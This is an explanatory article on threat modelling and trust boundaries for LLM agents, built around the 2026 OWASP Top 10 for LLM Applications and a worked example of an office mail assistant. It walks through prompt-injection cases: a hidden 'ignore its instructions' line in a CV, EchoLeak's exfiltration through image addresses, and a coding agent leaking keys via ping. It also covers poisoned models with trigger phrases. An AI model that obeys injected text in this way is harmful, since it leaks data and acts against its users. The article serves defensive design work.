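# Designing trust boundaries for LLM agents with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

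## What is a trust boundary, and why does a language model blur it?

Threat modelling means studying a design for ways it could go wrong and deciding what to do about each one. Engineers usually work from a sketch of the system and try to do this early, because a flaw is much easier to fix in a sketch than in code that other programs already depend on.

Four questions organise most threat modelling work. The first is "What are we working on?" and the second is "What can go wrong?" The third asks how the team will deal with those problems, and the fourth is "Did we do a good job?" Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier led the design of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, defends the standard wording almost word by word in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), and says it was revised slowly between 2006 and 2014. He objects, for instance, when teams change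 the first question to "What are we building?", because that draws them into analysing the whole system, including parts finished long ago. The second question is loose on purpose, so that people without security training can answer it. The third allows for more than repairs, since a team can also remove a risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else, accept it, or decide not to build a feature. The fourth started as a check on whether a diagram and a list of threats existed. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* words it as "Did we do a good enough job?", which Shostack thinks suits beginners but takes attention off whether the practice is worthwhile over the years.

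### Zones and the lines between them

Teams often answer "What are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five things to draw: processes, data stores, external entities, data flows and trust boundaries. The small blog used as a teaching example in Salesforce's *Create a Threat Model* can illustrate all five. Its administrator, authors and anonymous readers are external entities because they are outside the designers' control. The web server is a process because it turns input into output. If the posts and passwords are kept in a database, the database is a data store. The arrows between these shapes are data flows, such as a login form sent to the server or a finished page sent back. A dotted line between the people and the web server marks the trust boundary.

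A trust zone is a part of a system in which the same parties control the contents and everything has the same authority. On the blog, the server and the database form one zone, because the administrator decides what runs there. The readers' browsers belong to another, because anybody on the internet can make a browser send anything. A trust boundary is the line between two zones, and each flow across it is a crossing. Calls that cross often need authentication (proof of who is calling) and authorisation (a check that the caller may make this request), according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the receiving side may have to validate the data or block it.

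GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* shows how quickly drawing a trust boundary reveals threats. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has a small program that runs inside a customer's cluster of machines and reports back to GitLab's servers. The cluster can be anywhere and under anyone's control, so the boundary falls between the cluster and GitLab's servers. Marking it on the diagram brings up two possible threats: the link might carry unencrypted traffic, and one customer's program might impersonate another's.

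Drawing a trust boundary as a dotted line on a diagram does not enforce it. Some engineers at Microsoft have used a stricter term, "security boundary", for one that code and data cannot cross unless a security policy authorises it. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, covers the history. Most of the trouble with language models comes from the difference between drawing a boundary and enforcing one.

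For "What can go wrong?", many teams start from a list of six classes of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, wrote it for Microsoft's own product teams, and the initials spell STRIDE. The paper appeared in an internal journal and stayed out of public reach for more than a decade, although Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* counts it as the first to give structure to the search for threats. On the blog, the classes look like this:

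- Spoofing: logging in as an author with a stolen password.
- Tampering: changing somebody else's post without permission.
- Repudiation: deleting a post and being able to deny it, because no log recorded the deletion.
- Information disclosure: reading drafts that the author has not published.
- Denial of service: flooding the server until nobody can load a page.
- Elevation of privilege: turning an ordinary reader's account into an administrator's.

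Microsoft still recommends the list to newcomers, with the warning that it can miss design flaws which only thinking like an attacker will catch.

### What an LLM agent consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next, adding one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, often over many steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by six security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

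An office mail assistant might read a company inbox, search the company's documents, keep notes, open support tickets and send mail. When an employee asks it to deal with the morning's messages, ordinary code assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one reply: the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the messages. The model continues this text, and its continuation includes a request in an agreed format, such as a search for the current price list. The code recognises the format and runs the search function, which is called a tool. Fetching passages from documents in this way is called retrieval. The code copies the passages into the context, and the model continues the longer text, perhaps with a request to send a reply. If the assistant also saves a note about a customer, that note is stored memory, and the code will copy it into the context of a later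 conversation.

An architecture diagram shows an agent's components as separate, but their contents are combined when the agent runs. The model receives a colleague's instructions and whatever outsiders have sent to the inbox as a single text.

### Why a database can keep commands and data apart

Databases had a problem of the same kind, and it has a good solution. On the blog, a visitor types an author's name into a search box, and the server has to put that name into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A careless programmer joins the pieces as text, so that a search for Jones produces this:

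`SELECT title FROM posts WHERE author = 'Jones'`

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name closes the quotation early. The database then receives a condition that is true of every row, so it returns every title in the table, including drafts. This is SQL injection, in which the database executes part of the visitor's data as a command.

The cure is the parameterised query, and the order of its steps matters.

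1. The server sends the command with a gap in it: `SELECT title FROM posts WHERE author = ?`
2. The database engine analyses the command and settles what it will do, which is to compare one column with one value and return titles.
3. The server sends the visitor's text separately.
4. The engine places that text in the gap as a value. A quotation mark in it is now one more character to compare, because the engine has already fixed the structure of the command.

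A developer can try to copy this with a language model by writing a template with a gap for the e-mail and adding a warning that the e-mail is only material to summarise. But the code converts the template, the warning and the e-mail into tokens and joins them into one sequence, so the e-mail has no separate channel. No stage settles what the instruction is before the e-mail arrives. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence, and any passage in it can change the result.

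Model makers add role tags, special markers around each passage that label it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the developer's text the most weight. The tags help, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and their effect depends on training. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the tags count inside a model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags, trained classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity, and then ran the classifiers on text whose style and tag disagreed. Style outweighed the tag, so a passage written like a user's message registered as user text even when it was tagged as tool output. This is a problem for any defence that relies on labels, because an attacker can choose the style of the text even though the company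 controls the tags.

### Prompt injection, and how far the comparison goes

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. It ranks first in the 2026 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a security community's list of risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the model reads for someone else. In the standard example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter never sees the line, which the candidate added without touching the recruiter's system.

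People who have defended websites are likely to see prompt injection as a form of SQL injection and try to fix it the same way. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that this is dangerous. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed many colleagues with web experience making the mistake. A SQL engine executes instructions and stores or compares data, so a defence can enforce a distinction that already exists. In an LLM, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions over anything in the data, and marking which part is data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries gave databases.

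Researchers are still looking for ways to make models reliably separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several possible routes, including typed regions of the context, data blocks that a model cannot act on, and training that would make labels effective "rather than merely decorative". It describes current delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practices that create no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture rests on a record of broken defences that goes back to image classifiers. Even if it is wrong, designers can't rely on the model for this separation, because no model today offers the guarantee that a parameterised query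 does.

David C also draws a lesson from SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when databases sat behind much of the web and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of leaks followed before better defaults made the attacks rare. Companies are now putting language models into most of their applications, and there may be no equivalent defaults to protect them.

### The confused deputy

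David C suggests treating prompt injection as a case of an older problem rather than as code injection. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in another file in SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One day a user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

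Nobody had broken in, and it is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The code that wrote debugging output to a file of the user's choice was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler its licence. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped for long, since SYSX held other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a way to state which authority a request relied on, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the billing file's name would not be enough to open it.

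The mail assistant is a deputy in this sense. It acts with the employee's access to documents and outgoing mail, but it reads text from people who lack that access. A stranger whose message causes it to forward a contract is using the employee's authority, much as the Tymshare user used the compiler's licence. A programmer can fix the compiler because one piece of code writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so each can be given the right authority. A model has no such separate parts. Its request to send a file comes out of one computation over the whole context, which is why David C calls the model "inherently confusable".

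### Two principles from the 1970s

If designers can't prevent the deputy from being confused, they can still limit what it can do and check its requests. Computer scientists formulated a principle for each of these defenses in the mid-1970s.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or attack and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once had slightly more permission than it needed. It required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it could run `ping`, a harmless-looking test of whether a machine responds, without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the address to be tested. Looking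 up that address would then send the keys to the attacker.

The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request, and the requests come in loose everyday language. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If applied strictly, this rule would let the mail assistant do very little after opening a message from outside. Much of the design work is restoring some of the assistant's usefulness without giving the sender more power than the rule allows.

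Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, with no way around the check. The checker therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. For the blog, a login does this. An agent's requests come from the model, which cannot reliably identify whose words in its context led to them, because its answer would be more text from the same computation.

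The trust boundary therefore has to go around the model, with its whole context on the untrusted side. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere propose treating the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats an ordinary process. In their design, a small amount of trusted code checks each of the model's requests against a policy and allows or refuses it. Labels inside the context can still reduce the number of bad requests, but the system's security must not depend on them. The check doesn't guarantee a sensible outcome, because somebody still has to write a policy that captures what the users and the company want. Once a stranger's message is in the mail assistant's context, the code that receives the assistant's next request to send mail has to treat it as a request the stranger might have written.

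## What is on the OWASP list, and how was it ranked?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance for software developers. It is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, and since 2023 it has kept a similar list for applications built on language models. Neither list is legally binding. But according to Respan, a company that sells security testing for agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, so a team may find these categories in a customer's questionnaire even if it never chose to use them.

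The 2026 edition came out on 3 August 2026 and replaced the 2025 edition, which was published in November 2024. OWASP (2026) is intended for developers, architects and security teams, and contains attack scenarios and countermeasures as well as a ranking. People looking for the new edition could easily end up with the old one. Eric (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese forum for IT workers, that nine days after the release OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, while the new document was on a separate resources page.

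Each entry has a code, such as LLM03:2026, that gives its rank and edition. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the document's diagram of three rings. The outer ring holds ways into a system, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the resulting harm. The entries below follow the order of the rings, because that is roughly how an attack unfolds.

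### Ways in

OWASP's entry on prompt injection (LLM01:2026) covers text that makes a model depart from its instructions, including instructions hidden in images or audio. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes an attack that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak secrets through the formatted text it displayed, without any action by the user. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025. Some injections persist across conversations. If the mail assistant saves an outsider's instruction in a note about a customer, the instruction comes back in every conversation that loads the note. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's main advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go.

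Supply chain (LLM04:2026) covers the parts of an application that other people made, including pre-trained models, datasets, software packages, and adapters (small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining it). For example, if an attacker breaks into a public service that converts models between file formats, a team could download a converted model with the right name and a convincing description, and run the attacker's version. The description, often called a model card, doesn't prove where the model came from. OWASP recommends signatures and file hashes (short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the file).

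Data and model poisoning (LLM05:2026) means corrupting the data that a model learns from or looks things up in, or interfering with the training itself. A poisoned model can be very hard to spot because it may work normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and routine tests don't contain that phrase. OWASP's advice is mostly to record where data came from, control who can add to it, and watch for odd behaviour after each update. A poisoned model that a team downloads also belongs under supply chain, and OWASP doesn't claim that the entries never overlap.

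### Weaknesses that make an attack worse

Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) means that a system gives a model more power to do damage than its job requires, whatever caused the model to misbehave. OWASP names too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy as the root causes. Respan's example is an extension that only has to read a mailbox but can also send mail. Another is a tool for reading a database that logs in with an account allowed to change and delete rows. The countermeasures belong in ordinary code, which should hold the credentials, give each operation the fewest permissions it needs, and check every privileged call against a fixed set of rules just before it runs.

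Hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026) is the extraction or reconstruction of material that developers give the model but don't mean users to see, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions, and retrieved policy text. An attacker who learns the exact names and parameters of the mail assistant's tools can write a much better injection, and one who finds a password there can use it without an injection. OWASP tells developers to assume that people will discover the hidden context, to keep credentials out of it, and never to rely on the prompt alone to stop an unauthorised request.

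Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026) concern search by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector store is a database of embeddings, which many agents search to find documents for their context. SC Media notes that if a software company keeps all its customers' documents in one store, a customer may be able to infer what is in another's documents, even though everyone has logged in properly. Attackers can also work backwards from the numbers to the original text. OWASP lists these weaknesses separately from prompt injection because they don't require an instruction hidden in a document. The main countermeasure is a search that checks the user's permissions before it returns anything.

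Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) occurs when an application passes a model's output to another program without checking it. A browser might run a script in the output, or a database might execute a command in it. The 2026 edition adds programs that automatically fetch any image or link in a reply. An attacker can use these to send data out by getting the model to write an address that contains the stolen text. Developers should treat a model's output like input from an untrusted user and encode it for the program that receives it, using parameterised queries for databases and escaped text for web pages.

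OWASP draws these four with dashed outlines because each can belong to more than one ring. For example, a tool that an attacker has taken over is both an excessive agency problem and the attacker's way in.

### The harm

Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026) happens when confidential data gets out through an unapproved channel. For example, an employee can innocently paste customer records into a prompt that the system later draws on to answer someone else. Data can also escape through tool call arguments, logs, or the timing and length of replies. OWASP advises classifying and redacting data in these channels as strictly as in answers, and restricting what the model can read.

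Unbounded consumption (LLM06:2026) means that an application doesn't effectively limit how much computing it will do. One request can set off long reasoning, repeated model calls, searches and retries. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that it can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". The company pays for these operations, while the request costs an attacker almost nothing. An agent stuck in a loop can run up the same bill without an attacker. Limiting the number of requests works poorly because a few expensive ones will still get through. Teams need caps on spending, tokens and the number of steps an agent may take. The entry also covers copying a model by querying it at scale.

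Misinformation (LLM07:2026) is false, incomplete or unsupported output that is believable enough for a person or a program to act on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer's assistant reports a nonexistent critical vulnerability and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for it. The mail assistant can open tickets, so it could mislead an engineer in the same way. OWASP recommends that the system base its outputs on current, authoritative sources and verify claims before acting on them.

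### What changed since 2025

OWASP kept the ten categories, renamed one and changed the rank of eight.

| Entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images and audio |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Little change |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Refers to OWASP's list for agents |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Adds model files that are not what they claim to be |
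| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Adds fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Stresses cheap requests that cause expensive work |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Stresses wrong answers that set off actions |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Formerly system prompt leakage, now all hidden context |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Unchanged |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Adds terminals, automatic fetching and insecure generated code |

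Unbounded consumption rose the most, although Invicti says excessive agency did. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to practitioners' growing concern about cost, and the rise of misinformation to incident data. Practitioners' concerns and incident data both supported the rise of excessive agency.

A risk can fall in the table without having shrunk. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry's scope. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent. The renumbering also makes a code ambiguous without its year, since LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025 and is unbounded consumption now.

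OWASP also moved its references to other security frameworks. The 2025 edition had links under every entry. In 2026 a single appendix maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and fixes the version of each, so that the references stay correct when somebody updates a framework. Invicti names them:

- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.
- MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue for attacks on ordinary computers and networks.
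- MITRE CWE, a numbered dictionary of software weaknesses.
- The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute.
- NIST AI 600-1, which applies that framework to generative AI.
- The AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.
- OWASP's own Top 10 for agentic applications.
- OWASP's guidance on data security for generative AI.
- OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, for rating how severe a flaw is.

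The appendix is useful to a company whose auditors already work with one of these frameworks. If its bug tracker uses CWE numbers, for instance, the security team can look up the weaknesses that correspond to improper output handling and find old bugs of the same kind. But the mapping only matches terms, so it is not evidence that a control listed in the other framework will work on a language model.

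### Votes, incidents and their weights

Earlier editions ranked the risks by the votes of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026, the project leads compared the vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to be sorted, and the remaining 1,075 did not affect the ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to consider in the decision.

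The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security quotes the leads as explaining that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.

Votes count for 75% of a risk's rank and incidents for 25%. For example, if a risk ranked ninth by votes and second by incidents, its weighted average would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, so it would climb about two places. This is close to what happened to misinformation, which ranked near the bottom by votes and near the top by incidents.

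The same weighted average of ranks does not explain why prompt injection came first. Voters ranked it first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten, so its rank there was eleventh at best and its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked similarly on both, would average about 2 and take first place. The leads must therefore have combined something finer than ranks, perhaps scores that put prompt injection far ahead among voters, or used their own judgement to settle the order. Either way, prompt injection owes its first place to opinion.

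### Is there a defence effect?

The leads attribute the missing incidents to what they call a defence effect. They argue that security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

The count depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how often successful attacks appear in a public database under the right heading. If the defence effect is real, it lowers the success rate, so there should be many failed attempts, and companies with weak defences should suffer far more than companies with strong ones. If prompt injection is instead rarer than practitioners believe, attempts should be few everywhere, even against unprotected applications.

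Both explanations predict the same short list of incidents, and the incident record isn't enough to choose between them because it contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. It omits blocked attempts, how many applications were running, and how well their owners had defended them.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Wiz reports that Forcepoint X-Labs, a security company's research group, catalogued ten injection texts in the wild in April 2026, some of them hidden in PDF layers as white text on a white background. Attackers are therefore trying, but ten examples don't show how often. Wilson says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and Wiz says that filters placed in front of a model do not stop attackers who adapt to them. If both are right, it's hard to see how filters and better models could be keeping the count so low,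 unless few attackers have adapted yet. Companies may also have limited the damage by giving their models little to do, in which case injections succeed without causing anything that anyone would report.

The way the incidents were sorted may also explain the low number of prompt injections. When an e-mail makes an assistant leak a contract, the cause is prompt injection and the result is sensitive information disclosure, which is why OWASP's diagram puts prompt injection in the outer ring and disclosure at the centre. People who report a leak usually know what got out but may never learn how. If the classifiers filed such cases under the result, the number of prompt injections would be low even if successful attacks were common.

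Running unprotected decoy assistants and counting the attacks on them could test whether defences lower the count. Logs of blocked attempts from a few large companies would also help. Until then, the explanation is plausible but unproven. The leads apply it only to the risk where the data contradicted the voters most awkwardly, though strong defences could equally explain a low count for supply chain attacks.

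The designers of the mail assistant don't have to wait for the answer. Any stranger can send it a message for free, and the damage from one successful attack depends on what the assistant can do.

Misinformation shows the opposite disagreement, ranking higher in the record than in the vote, and the gap is the widest on the list. The leads point out that a wrong answer turns into a wrong action when it drives a tool call, and that this happens more often in the record than the vote implies. Invicti's explanation is that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. That may be true, but the data sources could also account for part of the gap. A vulnerability database collects software flaws, while a database of AI harms is likely to collect embarrassing mistakes, which language models make often and without any attacker. The voters are security people, and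 some may not have considered an honest error a security risk. The errors can still do harm, so the higher rank seems reasonable even if the gap is partly a result of how the data was collected.

### What a general ranking can say about one system

The ranking averages over many kinds of application, so it may not match the risks of any particular one. A team can use it to find risks it has probably overlooked and to see where others have had problems, but it doesn't account for what the team's own agent can reach. If a software company keeps a hundred customers' documents in one vector store, vector and embedding weaknesses may be its worst problem, even though they rank near the bottom of the list. The mail assistant uses a model that somebody else trained, so the training part of data and model poisoning is mostly for the supplier to deal with, though an employee could still plant a false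 document in the files the assistant searches.

Respan suggests naming the feature that makes each of the ten entries possible, such as the retrieval pipeline for LLM09 or the tool definitions for LLM03. If the team can't name a feature for an entry, either the entry is out of scope or the team has forgotten part of the system.

Eric read the countermeasures for all ten entries and grouped the entries by the kind of defence they need. For six of them (LLM01, 02, 03, 08, 09 and 10), the main defences were least privilege, authorisation by the server, or checks at the point where the output is used. All six can arise while the system handles a single request. Supply chain problems and poisoning enter when a team obtains or updates components, so checking each request will not catch them. Unbounded consumption needs budgets, and misinformation needs fact-checking. This grouping is more useful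 for planning than the ranks because it shows which entries one piece of work can cover.

He also notes that attacks in the diagram move inwards from the outer ring, while OWASP has defenders start at the centre, by deciding which harm the system must not cause, and work outwards. There is therefore no standard entry to fix first. A law firm would probably start with sensitive information disclosure, while a start-up with a free chatbot and little money might start with unbounded consumption.

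For every system, the project leads advise readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and instead build its surroundings so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Wilson says that the community behind the list also compared prompt injection with SQL injection at first, but has since dropped the comparison. The project's September announcement (OWASP, 2026) quotes him calling for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do".

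Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with the principle but expects the industry to misread it. He told ReversingLabs that an agent produces new behaviour every time it runs, so nobody can inspect and approve that behaviour in advance, and more gates and approval steps will not make it safe. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. Quick detection helps, but a thief can copy a customer list in a moment. Some limits also work without predicting what the agent will do. If the mail assistant's credentials open only one employee's documents, a stranger who takes control of it can't reach the rest of the company's documents.

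The advice is harder to follow for misinformation. A permission check can stop the assistant from sending a contract to a stranger, but it won't stop the assistant from opening a ticket about a fault that doesn't exist, because the assistant is allowed to open tickets.

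## How is an agent divided into trust zones?

To use the OWASP list on its own agent, a team needs a map of where text gets in, what the agent can do, and who is in a position to interfere. GitLab's shortest guide to threat modelling asks for a diagram on which the team marks where untrusted input comes from and where the level of trust changes. For an agent, that takes four steps:

1. Make three lists: every source of text that can end up in the context, every place the model's output can go, and every identity the agent uses, meaning the accounts, keys and logins it acts with.
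2. For each part of the system on those lists, ask who can write to it and what somebody who controlled it could do.
3. Group the parts that have the same answers into a zone. If one part has two different answers, split it.
4. Mark each flow of data or requests between zones.

The first list should cover more than the chat box. Schneider (2026), a security architect, points out in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that an attacker can also get in through tool results, retrieved documents and messages from other agents. Tool descriptions belong on the list too, because the tool's maker writes them and the model reads them to choose a tool. The list of outputs should include outputs nobody deliberately sends, such as the automatic image requests in OWASP's entry on improper output handling.

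An agent's identities determine what an attacker who controls it could do. If the assistant searches documents with one account for the whole company instead of each employee's own login, an attacker who takes control of it through a junior employee's email can read the directors' files. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a playbook for a framework that the Cloud Security Alliance publishes, treats this kind of misuse, known as a confused deputy, as a trust boundary problem for the same reason.

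The diagram needs enough detail for a reader to answer the questions. GitLab gives two drawings of its cluster program. The first shows the program, an arrow labelled "talks to" and a box for GitLab, which is accurate but suggests hardly any threats. The second names the proxy, the server behind it and the storage service behind that, so a reader can ask what each one accepts from the one before. A box labelled "AI" with an arrow to "company data" has too little detail, like the first drawing.

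### The mail assistant, part by part

Employees use the mail assistant through a browser panel, and a provider hosts the assistant's language model. The code that assembles the context passes the model's tool requests to the tool gateway. The gateway is ordinary code that allows, refuses or holds each request, and only it has the tool credentials.

| Part | Who can write to it | What somebody who controlled it could do | Zone |
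|---|---|---|---|
| Text of messages, attachments and web pages | Anybody | Put text into the context | Outside world |
| Requests typed into the panel | The employee | Ask for anything the employee may do | User |
| Context and model output | Everybody whose text is in the context | Request any tool call and show the employee any text | Model with its context |
| Gateway code and rules | The company's developers | Use every credential the assistant has | Tool gateway |
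| Mail service, document store, ticket system | Administrators and employees | Read or change company records | Company systems |
| Stored notes | The model, through the gateway | Put text into later contexts | Company systems |
| Hosted model, packages, third-party tool servers | The supplier | Change how the assistant behaves | Suppliers |

Some parts, such as the inbox, need splitting. The mail service belongs with the company's systems because administrators control it, but the text of the messages belongs to the outside world because anyone who knows the address can send one. The developer's instructions don't have their own row because they ship with the code that assembles the context and change only when the developers release a new version.

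The employee has a separate zone because an employee is allowed to do less than the company's systems can do. Asking the assistant to sort the mail also doesn't give it all of the employee's permissions. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, assumes that users who delegate a task don't necessarily intend to give the agent authority over everything it can reach.

### Eight crossings

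The flows between these zones make eight crossings.

| No. | Crossing | Example | Whose words can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside text to the context | A customer's message and its attachment | The sender |
| 2 | User to the context | "Deal with the morning's messages" | The employee, and the author of anything the employee pastes |
| 3 | Stored documents and notes to the context | A price list, or a note about a customer | Whoever wrote the document or influenced the note |
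| 4 | Model output to the tool gateway | A request to send a reply | Anybody whose text is in the context |
| 5 | Gateway to company systems | A search, a new ticket, a saved note | Anybody whose text is in the context, within the gateway's rules |
| 6 | Model output to the user's screen | A summary with links | Anybody whose text is in the context |
| 7 | Anything to the outside world | A sent reply, or an image request from the browser | Anybody whose text is in the context |
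| 8 | Suppliers to the running system | A new model version, a package update, a changed tool description | The supplier, or somebody who has broken into the supplier |

A single request can use most of them. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's messages (2). The model issues a tool call for the new mail (4), the gateway fetches it from the mail service (5), and the customers' text enters the context (1). One customer wants a price, so the model issues a call for a document search (4), the gateway runs it (5), and the price list comes back (3). The model then issues a call to send an answer (4), the gateway passes the answer to the mail service (5), and the answer leaves the company (7). Finally, a summary appears on the employee's screen (6).

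The customers' text counts as crossing 1 even though it arrives from the company's own mail service, because the number depends only on who wrote the text.

Crossing 6 needs its own number even though the employee is allowed to see the mail, as EchoLeak, a leak from Microsoft's Copilot, shows. Schneider's talk *Every Component Passed Review* describes how researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated it. They sent a message containing invisible text, and nobody had to open it. Days later, the user asked Copilot to summarise recent mail. The invisible text instructed the model to build an image address out of the most sensitive material it could find, and the user's browser sent that material out by requesting the image. On the mail assistant's map, the attack enters at 1 and leaves through 6 and 7. Once the message was in the context, the attack needed no further tool call, so a gateway would have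 had no call to refuse.

The MAESTRO playbook recommends checking every pair of zones, fifteen pairs for six zones, for each point where something flows between them. Some flows are not numbered because the model has no part in them, such as when an employee opens a document in a browser or approves a call that the gateway has held. Ordinary logins and permissions protect these flows.

Pairs of zones with no flow between them need more care. The map has no line from the model straight to the company's systems, but this is accurate only while the code around the model has no credentials of its own. If a developer lets that code query the ticket database directly, the system gains a ninth crossing that nobody has examined.

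Context also goes the other way, to the provider that hosts the model. The team can record this flow with crossing 8, along with the kinds of data the provider may receive.

### Why the model is only partly trusted

Designers of agent systems disagree about which trust zone the model belongs in. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, has three domains: an untrusted input world, a protected core, and an output world of tools and logs. It puts the reasoning engine in the protected core, along with the context and memory. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for checking what company agents do, puts the model in a planner zone that it calls untrusted.

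The two labels are compatible because a component can need protection even if its output can't be trusted. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the model's weights and system prompt among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output other code must validate. For the mail assistant, this means protecting the model from tampering at crossing 8 and checking its output at crossings 4 and 6. The context is harder to fit into a protected core because it includes strangers' messages by design.

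*Agentao* describes the model as a component that attackers may manipulate and that may also misunderstand a policy, overgeneralise or choose an unsafe action by itself. The maintainers of Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills for people who look after open-source software, call the model a "semi-trusted executor" for similar reasons. Their enforcement code treats injected instructions and mistakes the same way. This makes a check at crossing 4 simpler, because it only has to decide whether the assistant may send this file to this address, without finding out the reason for the request.

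The company still has to trust the model with part of the job. Ordinary code can check a recipient against a list, but it can't check that a summary is faithful or that a reply answers the customer's question. If the company didn't trust the model to do that work well, it would have no reason to use the assistant. But it never relies on the model to decide what is allowed.

The facts behind a permission check must then come from somewhere else. In *VeriWeave Govern*, the user's identity and role and the data's classification arrive through a separate zone with its own authentication. *AgentCap* (2026), a system for authorising tool calls, takes its labels for the source of text from configuration that the deployer writes.

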